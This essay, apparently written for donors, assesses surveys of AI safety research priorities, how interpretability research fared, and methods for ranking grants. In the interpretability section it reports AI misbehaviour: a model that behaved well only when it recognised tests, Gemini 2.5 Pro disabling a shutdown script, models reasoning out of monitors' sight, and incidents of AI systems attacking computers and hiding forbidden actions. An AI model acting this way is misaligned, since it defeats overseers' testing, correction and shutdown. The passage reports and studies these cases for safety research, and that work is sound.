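The MATS representative gave a better reason to look beyond the favourites, remarking that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. If so, good projects of that kind may be going unfunded while interpretability has plenty of money. The representative sees many applicants, so the remark is worth following up, but it is only one person's impression, and a donor would still have to find the projects.

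Berg and colleagues also warned readers not to conclude that everyone should leave theory for mechanistic interpretability. The warning suited their company, which expected its own work to count as theory, but it was correct. Even if every respondent was right that interpretability was more promising, the thousandth researcher to work on it might add less than the fiftieth to work on theory.

AE Studio has described its respondents less carefully. In May 2024 it called them an "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers". In September, *The case for a negative alignment tax* described them as over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, a slight overstatement, since 80% of 124 is 99. AE Studio's website later called them "top alignment researchers". The current version of the site no longer mentions the survey but still gives the figure of fewer than one in ten, in the present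 tense and as a fact about alignment researchers in general, with no date or sample size. A donor who reads it in late 2026 cannot tell from the site that the figure comes from about 125 volunteers in early 2024, most of whom had been in the field for less than two years.

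## Interpretability: what became of a favourite of 2023 and 2024

Others besides AE Studio's volunteers favoured interpretability in early 2024. Euan McLean had spent the previous year interviewing AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and they named mechanistic interpretability more often than any other research direction. Nearly three years of research have followed, long enough to ask whether a donor who took their advice would have funded useful work.

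### Six votes out of seventeen

McLean interviewed 17 people for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean looked for a variety of opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior people, and took those who were easy to track down. All 17 already believed to some degree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. McLean also approached some MIRI staff, but none were available, which was unfortunate because many interviewees criticised MIRI.

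McLean asked which line of research or other activity would do the most to reduce existential risk, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. This is a better question for a donor than how "promising" a direction is, because interviewees had to choose between options with a specific goal in mind. McLean also asked them to answer from their own view of the world instead of deferring to others. But the wording varied somewhat between interviews, and people understood the questions differently.

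Six people named mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its behaviour, and four wanted more governance research or technical work that would help with governance. Two were interested in controlling potentially dangerous AI systems by means other than changing their goals.

These numbers are so small that if one supporter of interpretability had preferred evaluations, the two would have tied at five votes each. The other eleven interviewees did not necessarily disagree with the six supporters. Not every topic came up in every interview, and McLean warns readers not to count silence as disagreement. For the same reason, the two votes against interpretability don't show that it was more controversial than evaluations or governance.

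Interviewees who favoured mechanistic interpretability hoped that reverse-engineering a neural network would let them check a model for deception before release, watch it for dangerous changes while it was running, and find out what had gone wrong after an accident.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described interpretability as "big if true". Neural networks may contain no structure that people can understand, but if such structure exists, the benefits for safety could be enormous.

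Evan Hubinger of Anthropic found it hard to imagine success without interpretability, except by luck. Hubinger considered deception the main danger to test for. Developers can change how they train a model to try to avoid deception, but they have little idea whether a given change makes it more or less likely. Hubinger thought the only way to rule out deception completely was to look inside the model.

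Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted a larger share of work to go to black-box evaluations. Researchers already knew how to make progress on those, and Cotra thought they might provide up to 85% of what was needed. Interpretability might provide 100% after some breakthroughs, but Cotra doubted there was time for them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also wanted relatively more work on evaluations.

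Nanda and Hubinger both worked at companies with interpretability teams, and Nanda ran one of those teams, so neither was a neutral judge. But all three had made claims specific enough for later research to support or undermine.

### Sparse autoencoders lose to a simpler method

Neural networks were hard to interpret partly because their individual neurons, the small units that do much of the computing, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that translates the activity of the first into a long list of new units, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that each new unit would stand for a single concept.

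Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare these units with, so it was hard to tell how well the method worked. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with very difficult problems, the method should already be useful for something.

They chose to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. They built detectors from about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the first set. The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number inside the model.

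The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had expected the sparse autoencoder to have an advantage there, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that used one unit of the sparse autoencoder could not fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 units handled familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

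Sparse autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details, such as ending in a bracket. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect misleading patterns of this kind about as well.

The two teams shared some members, including Nanda, so their findings are not fully independent. But Nanda's group had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders and had good reason to want them to succeed, which makes the negative result more believable. Smith and colleagues gave the work lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but they did not call the method useless. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

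This result doesn't count against interpretability in general, because a linear probe also works on the numbers inside a model. Using those numbers directly worked very well on this task, and translating them into readable concepts first made the results worse. The DeepMind team was surprised by how good the probes were and thought that companies could use them to monitor their most advanced models with little compute.

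### The "pragmatic" turn

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced a broader change of plan in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, both its own and other people's, and said that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as how large models act over many steps.

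They admitted their own mistakes. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress largely by how accurately these reproduced a model's internal activity with few active units. The score improved, but nobody could say how good it had to be for the method to be useful. They now recommend "proxy tasks", tests on today's models chosen so that success would count as progress towards the eventual aim. One example is to give a model a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it.

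Readers disagreed about the new plan. One objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted what understanding mechanics would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A third called the outcome entirely foreseeable and criticised the field for worshipping geniuses. This reader had been sceptical for years, and in 2021 had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems.

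Nanda and colleagues accepted much of the first objection. They could not rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time, and they wanted some of the field to continue with it. But they thought an additional researcher should probably do something more practical. This is a claim about marginal value, which McLean had not asked about. By 2025 the direction was no longer small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in the catalogue of research agendas that also lists AE Studio's work, estimates that it had the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working on it full time.

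### Audits of released models

The DeepMind team's favourite example of practical interpretability came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved as ethically as possible whenever it noticed one.

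Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers can add or subtract such patterns, called steering vectors, to change a model's behaviour. Subtracting this one only partly solved the problem, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The case fits what McLean's interviewees had hoped for, because researchers used a model's internals to find bad behaviour hidden from its testers. It also supports part of Hubinger's worry about black-box methods, since the test results were reassuring but wrong. But the researchers did not have to reverse-engineer the model. Sparse autoencoders, despite all the work put into them, did no better than the simple steering vector. McLean had listed steering vectors separately from mechanistic interpretability, among a few "honorable mentions".

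A donor who funded interpretability in 2024 could still fairly claim some credit, because interpretability researchers did the work and their years of studying the insides of models left them well placed to do it. The claim would be weaker if the donor had restricted the money to reverse-engineering.

There is also evidence for Cotra's view. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. They began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

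Written reasoning may become less helpful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, black-box methods will miss more, and methods that examine a model's internals will become more valuable. Lindsey works on interpretability and has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence comes from two competing companies.

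Lindsey also describes investigations of real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The interpretability teams at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore moved away from the programme that made interpretability so exciting in 2023, but they have become more useful to the people who test models.

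### Second thoughts about neurons

The ambitious programme has meanwhile had some of its best news in years. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activity count separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

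The two percentages come from different models and methods, so they do not measure how far the field has advanced. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what one counts as a single job. But other findings point the same way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in another open model at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

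Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons respond and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron looks incoherent if judged only by two of its topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

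A model with readable neurons could still be too big for people to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If this pattern holds for the most advanced models, people will need a lot of automated help to read them, even if Cammarata is right about every neuron.

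The evidence that readable neurons are also useful is mixed so far. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than such classifiers in 2025. But neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

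Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Testing only the model's answers might not have revealed this.

### Were the experts right?

The six interviewees who named interpretability were right if the standard is whether it would produce anything useful for safety. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone is enough to meet that standard. But the standard is low, and several of the directions they did not name would probably meet it too.

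It is harder to say whether they were right for the right reasons. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues still thought near-complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach, and work on neurons since then has not achieved it. Hubinger considered interpretability essential for ruling out deception, but no method described here can do that. Nanda's "big if true" has held up better, but partly because it allowed for failure. Cotra was right that simple tests would achieve a lot and that big breakthroughs might not arrive quickly, although her preferred method has become less dependable because models can recognise tests.

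McLean asked which direction would reduce existential risk *the most*. Nobody can check the answer, because that would mean measuring how much risk interpretability, evaluations and governance have each removed.

Judgements of interpretability also depend on when they are made. In December 2025, when one of the leading teams announced its disappointment, the enthusiasm of 2023 looked excessive. A year later, some of that enthusiasm has returned because of the argument that neurons are readable. Both judgements may seem premature in 2028.

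When researchers rate a direction highly, more of them work on it and more donors fund it. A hundred people will usually produce something useful over three years, while five people in a neglected field may not, even if their idea is better. Favourites could therefore produce more results than other directions even if the experts who chose them had no foresight.

Even without that problem, how one direction turned out would be weak evidence about experts' judgement in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directions experts favour turn out well 60% of the time if the experts have some foresight and 40% of the time if they have none. A donor who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the experts have foresight should raise that to only 60% after seeing one favourite succeed, or to about 69% after seeing six out of ten succeed.

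A proper test would need low-rated directions as well as favourites, a definition of success agreed in advance, and some adjustment for the money and labour each direction received. Seventeen interviews that produced a handful of popular answers can't meet these requirements. The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which asked specialists to rate 105 areas, comes much closer. In a few years, somebody could check whether its top-rated areas had achieved more per researcher than its lowest-rated ones.

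## Pricing people and projects against each other: a 2024 survey on grantmaking

A ranking of research directions doesn't help a donor choose between training another researcher, supporting a journalist who writes about AI and keeping a think tank open. Scott Alexander, who makes some AI safety grants, wanted to know how other people compared such options. *Open Thread 343*, one of the weekly discussion threads on his blog, linked to a survey of about 15 minutes for readers with "experience/familiarity" in AI grantmaking, alignment or policy.

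Alexander published the results on 21 August 2024. Alexander kept 50 of the 61 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension question at the start. Readers decided for themselves whether they were familiar enough with the field to take part. Alexander recommended the results only as "a very rough starting point".

### A researcher as the unit of value

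Alexander used a researcher graduating from a programme like MATS as the unit, rather than dollars, because someone who gives away $20,000 a year and someone who directs $20 million may have very different ideas of what a dollar can do. A respondent who thought a new AI journalist would do as much good as two such researchers would answer 2.

One item on the list was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with the right values. The median respondent thought this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander rounded the figure to $100,000 and used it to convert the other answers into dollars, but called the conversion experimental and warned that the estimates behind it varied widely.

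The comparisons that readers drew in the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* imply these medians:

| Good | Median value in researchers |
|---|---|
| Improving US AI policy by five percentage points | 65 |
| Improving a big AI company's attitude to safety by five percentage points | 20 |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
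| A good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A typical policy person | 0.7 |

Respondents also rated a US think tank on AI well above one at the United Nations, and valued an extraordinary technical researcher 1⅔ times as highly as a new organisation.

Some of these goods were ambiguous. One reader asked whether "technical AI academic" meant only professors or included doctoral students, and whether respondents should imagine a whole career's work when a question didn't specify a single year. A respondent who compared one year of an academic's time with a researcher's whole career would give a much lower number than one who compared two careers, even if they agreed about everything else.

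Other categories were too broad or left out the people a donor was most likely to hire. One commenter thought that even among very sharp technical researchers, the best could have ten thousand times the impact of the weakest who still counted as "extraordinary". The commenter also complained that, compared with a typical technical researcher, one kind of policy person on the list was badly underqualified and the other badly overqualified. In the commenter's view, someone who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates, but had no special connections, would be worth more than ten of the junior kind. If that is even roughly right, the 0.7 is a poor guide to the value of policy staff in general.

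### Ninety-three policy people

Readers soon began dividing the medians by one another. One calculated that it would take 93 typical policy people, or four and a third extraordinary ones, to improve US policy by five percentage points. By the same method, mass protests would improve it by 0.06%. The reader said a couple of these results sounded "super wrong" but declined to say which.

The figure of 93 comes from dividing 65 by 0.7. But it may not be what the median respondent believed, or what anyone believed, because the median of a set of ratios can be very different from the ratio of two medians. Suppose three people value two goods, X and Y, like this:

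| Respondent | Value of X | Value of Y | Y divided by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Third | 4 | 2 | ½ |
| Median | 2 | 2 | ½ |

None of the three respondents thinks that X and Y are equally valuable, and two of them think that Y is worth half as much as X. But the two medians are the same, so a reader who saw only the medians would conclude that X and Y were equally valuable.

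The medians expressed in researchers don't have this problem, because each respondent compared each good directly with a researcher. The problem arises when readers compare two of the other goods or convert a good into dollars. For example, multiplying 65 researchers by $125,000 each values the five-point policy improvement at about $8.1 million, but respondents who valued policy highly may also have had unusual opinions about money. Alexander published the answers without names, so a donor who cares about a particular pair of goods can calculate each respondent's own ratio and take the median.

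Respondents valued one policy person at a time, so even a correct ratio wouldn't tell us what 93 of them could do. Multiplying by 93 ignores the possibility that the first few people would find the most useful openings in government and leave little for the rest, or that a large group would achieve things no individual could.

The sample is also small, at 50 respondents, all volunteers. Even if they had been a random sample of a larger group, the usual 95% confidence interval for that group's median would run from the 18th lowest answer to the 18th highest. That interval could be very wide when estimates vary as much as Alexander says they did for money.

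### Five percentage points of what?

The policy item drew the most criticism. One commenter called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, controls many key hardware inputs, and has a budget of $6 trillion. The commenter did not believe that improving its AI policy by 5% could be worth only as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. The commenter admitted bias, but thought respondents greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the government.

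Alexander mostly agreed, but suggested as a counterargument that a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to buy a five-point improvement, because the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential. Another reader asked in what way the think tanks were influential.

If Alexander's guess was right, $8 million in a good grantmaker's hands would be worth at least as much as the policy improvement, however important the government is. But this supports only the comparison with money, not the claim that the improvement is worth just 65 researchers. Someone who thinks the improvement is worth 1,000 researchers, and that $8 million would buy it, should value $1 million at 125 researchers or more instead of eight. Alexander noticed this difficulty and was unsure how the counterargument fitted with the answers that compared technical work with policy.

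Alexander separated the answers of people with policy experience from those of people with technical experience, and also tried giving more weight to respondents who were more experienced or more trusted. Neither changed the results enough to be interesting. This is some evidence that the low value wasn't simply due to technical people favouring their own work, although splitting 50 people leaves small groups, and people who read the same blog may share opinions whatever their jobs.

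A second objection was that nobody knew what a 5% improvement meant. One reader first took it to mean the government would become 5% more competent at handling existential risk from AI. The reader thought the government's competence was close to zero, so a 5% gain would be tiny and 32.5 video makers could easily do better.

The survey defined the improvement in US AI policy, and a commenter quoted the definition in the discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. Respondents were asked to imagine the range of AI policies that the United States might adopt, from worst to best by their own standards. The range is currently centred on the 50th percentile, and the improvement would move the centre to the 55th without changing the spread.

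This is clearer, but the commenter who quoted it still called it poorly defined. The value of moving up five percentiles depends on how different the policies at those percentiles are. A respondent who expects US policy to be mediocre almost whatever happens would think the move achieves little, while one who thinks the country is finely balanced between a good treaty and an arms race could think it matters enormously. After reading the definition, and without having thought about it much, the reader who had preferred the video makers still preferred them, but now because the policies in that part of the range didn't seem very different.

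Respondents also used their own definitions of a good policy. One might have been thinking of a ban on training larger models, and another of light regulation that kept American companies ahead. Both could answer 65, but a donor who funded the policy one of them wanted might be funding something the other opposed. Asking about a named bill with a stated chance of passing could have produced more useful answers.

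The low rating of a UN think tank surprised one reader, who believed it would be the first of its kind and probably a necessary step towards international coordination. The reader said that many US think tanks had already turned to AI, including the most important one, apparently meaning RAND. Someone else replied that RAND's AI group was small compared with the rest of the organisation. The first reader agreed but said that it was growing, and that many other groups in and around government worked on AI safety and national security. Donors therefore have good reason to check who already does the work before relying on a high rating for think tanks as a class.

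### Do the answers make sense together?

One reader noticed in the raw data that two items had many missing answers, all from the earliest respondents. The items were an improvement in a big company's attitude to safety and a year of funding for someone called Edith. Alexander confirmed that both were added late, after more thought about the questions.

The missing answers also weaken the readers' estimate that a five-point improvement in US policy matters 3.25 times as much as the same improvement at one big company. That ratio divides 65, the figure for US policy, by 20, the figure for the company, and only the first includes more than a few of the early respondents. If people who answered in the first few hours had different opinions from those who came later, some of the gap between the two figures is due to who answered each question.

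The reader then left out those two items and analysed how answers on the remaining items were correlated. The items fell into fairly clear groups, with policy work and think tanks in one, outreach in another and technical work in a third. Respondents who put a high value on one item in a group tended to put a high value on the others in it. Several methods of analysis gave broadly the same groups.

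Respondents probably had real and fairly stable opinions about kinds of work, despite the vague questions. Random answers wouldn't produce such groups, and neither would disagreement only about the value of a typical researcher. Someone who thought little of researchers would give high numbers to everything else, so all the items would rise and fall together, and policy items wouldn't separate from outreach items.

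As the reader pointed out, this doesn't mean their values were right. A person who overrates think tanks will probably overrate policy staff as well. A median that falls between the groups may also describe few respondents, as with the threat scenarios in 2020. A donor with a firm view on whether policy work is effective could learn more from the respondents who share that view, and from how they rank the different kinds of policy work.

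### What an extra place at MATS costs

The most practical argument in the comments was about the researcher Alexander had used as the unit. A commenter who evidently worked with MATS wrote that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. That puts the cost at $20,000 to $25,000, which makes MATS look like good value.

In reply, another commenter distinguished the marginal graduate from the typical one. The objector also thought the cost was incomplete, because most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading about the subject, or have been heavily involved with other organisations in the field, and somebody has to pay for those. The objector thought MATS should probably get more funding, but not because of this argument.

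The MATS commenter replied that the $100,000 comparison was only a data point, and doubted that the last people admitted were much weaker. Participants had often done better or worse than MATS expected, even after it had reviewed their research plans. An extra place could also let MATS support another mentor, who might look for quite different qualities. The objector still argued that if MATS could tell who was better, it would admit those people first, so halving its budget would raise the average quality.

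The commenter estimated that the marginal participant would have to be worth less than about 80% of a typical one for "four to five times" to become "three to four times". The commenter didn't believe the drop was that large, partly because of how mentors choose participants, and pointed out that the sixth cohort was larger than any before it and, according to mentors, more skilled.

The sixth cohort is weak evidence, since the field was growing and better people may have been applying. A fair test would compare the last people admitted with the typical participant in the same year. But the point about surprises is a good one, because if nobody can predict who will do well, the last person admitted may be nearly as good as the rest. The drop in quality would also have to be huge to wipe out the advantage, since an extra graduate worth a quarter of a typical one would still justify a cost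 of $25,000.

The missing costs could matter more. If mentors' time and earlier training add about $75,000 per graduate, a place is no longer good value at $100,000. The MATS commenter noted that "creating" a researcher could mean either recruiting and retraining someone or everything that had made that person a good candidate. Respondents who took the second meaning were valuing something that MATS doesn't provide on its own.

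A grantmaker with $1 million could pay for 40 to 50 extra MATS places at $20,000 to $25,000 each, yet the median survey respondent thought the money was worth only eight typical researchers. Respondents may not have known how cheap a place was. They may also have included the missing costs, or doubted that MATS could find that many more good people and mentors.

The last possibility matters most for large gifts. In a later comment on the shortage of grantmakers, Alexander named MATS as one of five organisations that could do some good with an extra $10 million, though he called the list a quick illustration. At the quoted cost, $10 million would pay for at least 400 places. But the quote was for adding one person to a cohort, so a donor considering a gift of that size would need to ask MATS how much the four-hundredth place would cost.

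## Scoring 105 technical research areas, 2025

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about 105 narrow technical areas, whereas Alexander's respondents valued broad categories, such as a typical policy person. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results in May 2025. As far as the team knew, nobody had ranked the field's technical work in this way before.

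### Twenty categories and two questions

The team took most of the list from a 2024 review of open problems in making language models safe, then revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They sorted the areas into 20 categories, from cybersecurity and interpretability to fairness and privacy. This is a broad definition of AI safety, and the label changed with the audience. The subject was "assurance and reliability" on the survey form, reliability and security in the report, and safety and security in an abstract by O'Brien and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML. Someone who had published on privacy could be invited even if they didn't consider themselves an AI safety researcher.

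The team invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3%. The report gives 10.6%, which would be right for 500 invitations. Of the 43 who described their background, about half worked in academia and 84% named computer science or machine learning as their main field.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, at about ten minutes per category. For each area in a category, they then said how far they agreed with two statements:

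- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, which is far less than an existential catastrophe.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted money over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

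O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating, both on a scale from 1 to 5, to get a "promise score" of up to 25. They multiplied the ratings because they thought an area should do well on both to deserve priority.

The two numbers aren't proportional to quantities that it would make good sense to multiply, such as the amount of risk at stake and the share of it that $10 million would remove. "Strongly disagree" counts as 1 rather than 0, so an area that everybody considered vital but that $10 million could not advance at all would score 5, more than the lowest-ranked area got (4.67). Another problem is that importance assumes researchers solve the core challenges, while tractability requires only measurable progress, so an area could score 25 even if $10 million would barely reduce the risk.

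Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) combined such ratings differently in *AI Security Priorities*. They had 14 experts at a workshop rate the importance of 68 security projects from 1 to 5, then converted the five answers to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that one top rating counted as much as ten of the next best. They estimated cost-effectiveness by dividing average importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, at 46.89. A public hub of security guidance scored only 8.75 for importance but ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29 compared with 0.18 for the national strategy.

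The promise score does not account for how much work already exists in an area. Respondents may have considered this when rating tractability, since that statement was about additional money, but nobody knows how many did.

### Tests near the top, theory near the bottom

These were the ten highest scores, with the number of people who rated each area in brackets. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

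| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
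| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing ability in cyberattack and defence | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI agents behave together | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security where many agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating the cyber threat from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
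| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Six of the ten are ways of measuring dangerous AI capabilities. All six areas on interactions between agents ranked in the top 18.

The report extends this table to 15 "most promising" areas and states that each averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged less than 4 for tractability. The 11th, on safety when agents interact, averaged 3.86, and the 12th, on how language models reason, averaged 3.50. Exactly 15 areas do meet the cut-off, but they include the 16th and 19th instead of those two. The 12th also appears in the report's list of areas that are important but hard to advance with $10 million, so a donor could see it recommended for a small grant in one table and as a long-term bet in the next.

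That second list contains nine areas, mostly in security. Controlling who can access a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, had the largest gap. It averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which left it in 44th place. Securing the hardware and software supply chain averaged 4.57 and 3.00. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, averaged 4.57 and 3.43.

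Gekker and colleagues got a similar result a year later for confidential computing, which was fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects whose scores they published. Some of the team work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, so they had a reason to rate security as important but no obvious reason to rate a project as poor value.

Theory ranked low, as it had in AE Studio's survey, but the term covers two rather different subjects. Three areas in the general theory of why neural networks learn ranked last, each rated by three people. Ten to twelve people rated each of the six areas of theory aimed at safety, such as formal verification or the study of rational agents, and these came between 45th and 72nd.

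O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year limit puts slow research at a disadvantage. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the importance statement had no time limit and the six safety-theory areas still averaged only 3.5 for importance, compared with 3.8 for all ranked areas. But respondents disagreed more about the design of AI systems whose safety can be proved, which came 45th, than about any other area in the survey.

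Interpretability areas also ranked far apart. Checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th, while "feature and circuit analysis", the closest match to the reverse-engineering that excited people in 2023, came 60th out of 76. AE Studio had grouped interpretability with evaluations, and that group came first.

Most of that area's seven raters thought that success would significantly reduce the risk, and the rest disagreed, at least one of them strongly. Their average importance score was 3.43, fairly close to neutral, but none of them can have given a neutral answer, because the published average and variance fit only two sets of answers: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1.

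### First place on three ratings

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. The team dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or their tractability. Six of the top ten areas had four or fewer ratings on each question.

The area in first place had three ratings for importance, all of them 5. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance "neutral", its average importance would have been 4.50 instead of 5.00. Its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.13, putting it in joint fourth place.

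The eight areas with the fewest importance ratings, three each, all finished in the top 12 or the bottom nine. Small samples are more likely to produce extreme averages, so some of these are probably ordinary areas that all three raters happened to score high or low.

Twenty-nine areas have no score, which a reader can easily mistake for a low score. They include everything in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One is research on preventing AI from concentrating power, the risk that later ranked first in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Another is testing whether AI can do AI research, which was in the same category as the tests ranked second, third and fifth. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list.

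In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) studied how many raters a ranking of this kind needs. They used an exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They repeatedly drew random samples of the 91 people and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. With samples of 15 people, typically only 12 of the 20 ideas matched. The overlap rose to 15 ideas with 55 people and increased little after that. The ranking of all 205 ideas became very stable at about 45 people.

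Those samples came from the same 91 people whose ranking served as the standard, so the study tests whether a ranking is repeatable, not whether it is right. The health experts also had a simpler scale and answered five questions about each idea. Even so, no area in the AI survey had more than 16 raters, and the typical area had about five, so the exact order of its top ten would probably change if somebody repeated the survey.

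### Pulling extreme scores towards the average

A standard statistical correction for this problem is shrinkage, which moves each area's average towards the average for all areas, and moves it further when fewer people have rated the area. An area can have a very high average because it is exceptional or because its raters were generous, and the second explanation is much more plausible with three raters than with sixteen.

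O'Brien and colleagues did not apply shrinkage, but readers can do so roughly using their table of results. The size of the correction depends on how much respondents disagree about the same area and how much the areas really differ.

The team published disagreement figures only for the areas with the most and least disagreement, so a typical value has to come from another source. Gekker and colleagues found that ratings of the same project had an average standard deviation of 0.89 on a five-point scale, a variance of about 0.79.

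The 76 ranked areas averaged 3.82 for importance, and the variance of their averages was about 0.435, some of it due to chance. If ratings of the same area have a variance of 0.79, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.147 between areas, given how many ratings each one had. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.288 for the real differences between areas, or a standard deviation of 0.54.

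The share of its distance from the overall average that an area gets to keep is then:

real variance ÷ (real variance + rater variance ÷ number of ratings)

The share is 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.264), or 52%, with three ratings and 85% with sixteen. The perfect 5.00 for forecasting abilities therefore shrinks to 4.44, while the 4.38 for finding hidden capabilities shrinks only to 4.29. The gap between them falls from 0.62 points to 0.15.

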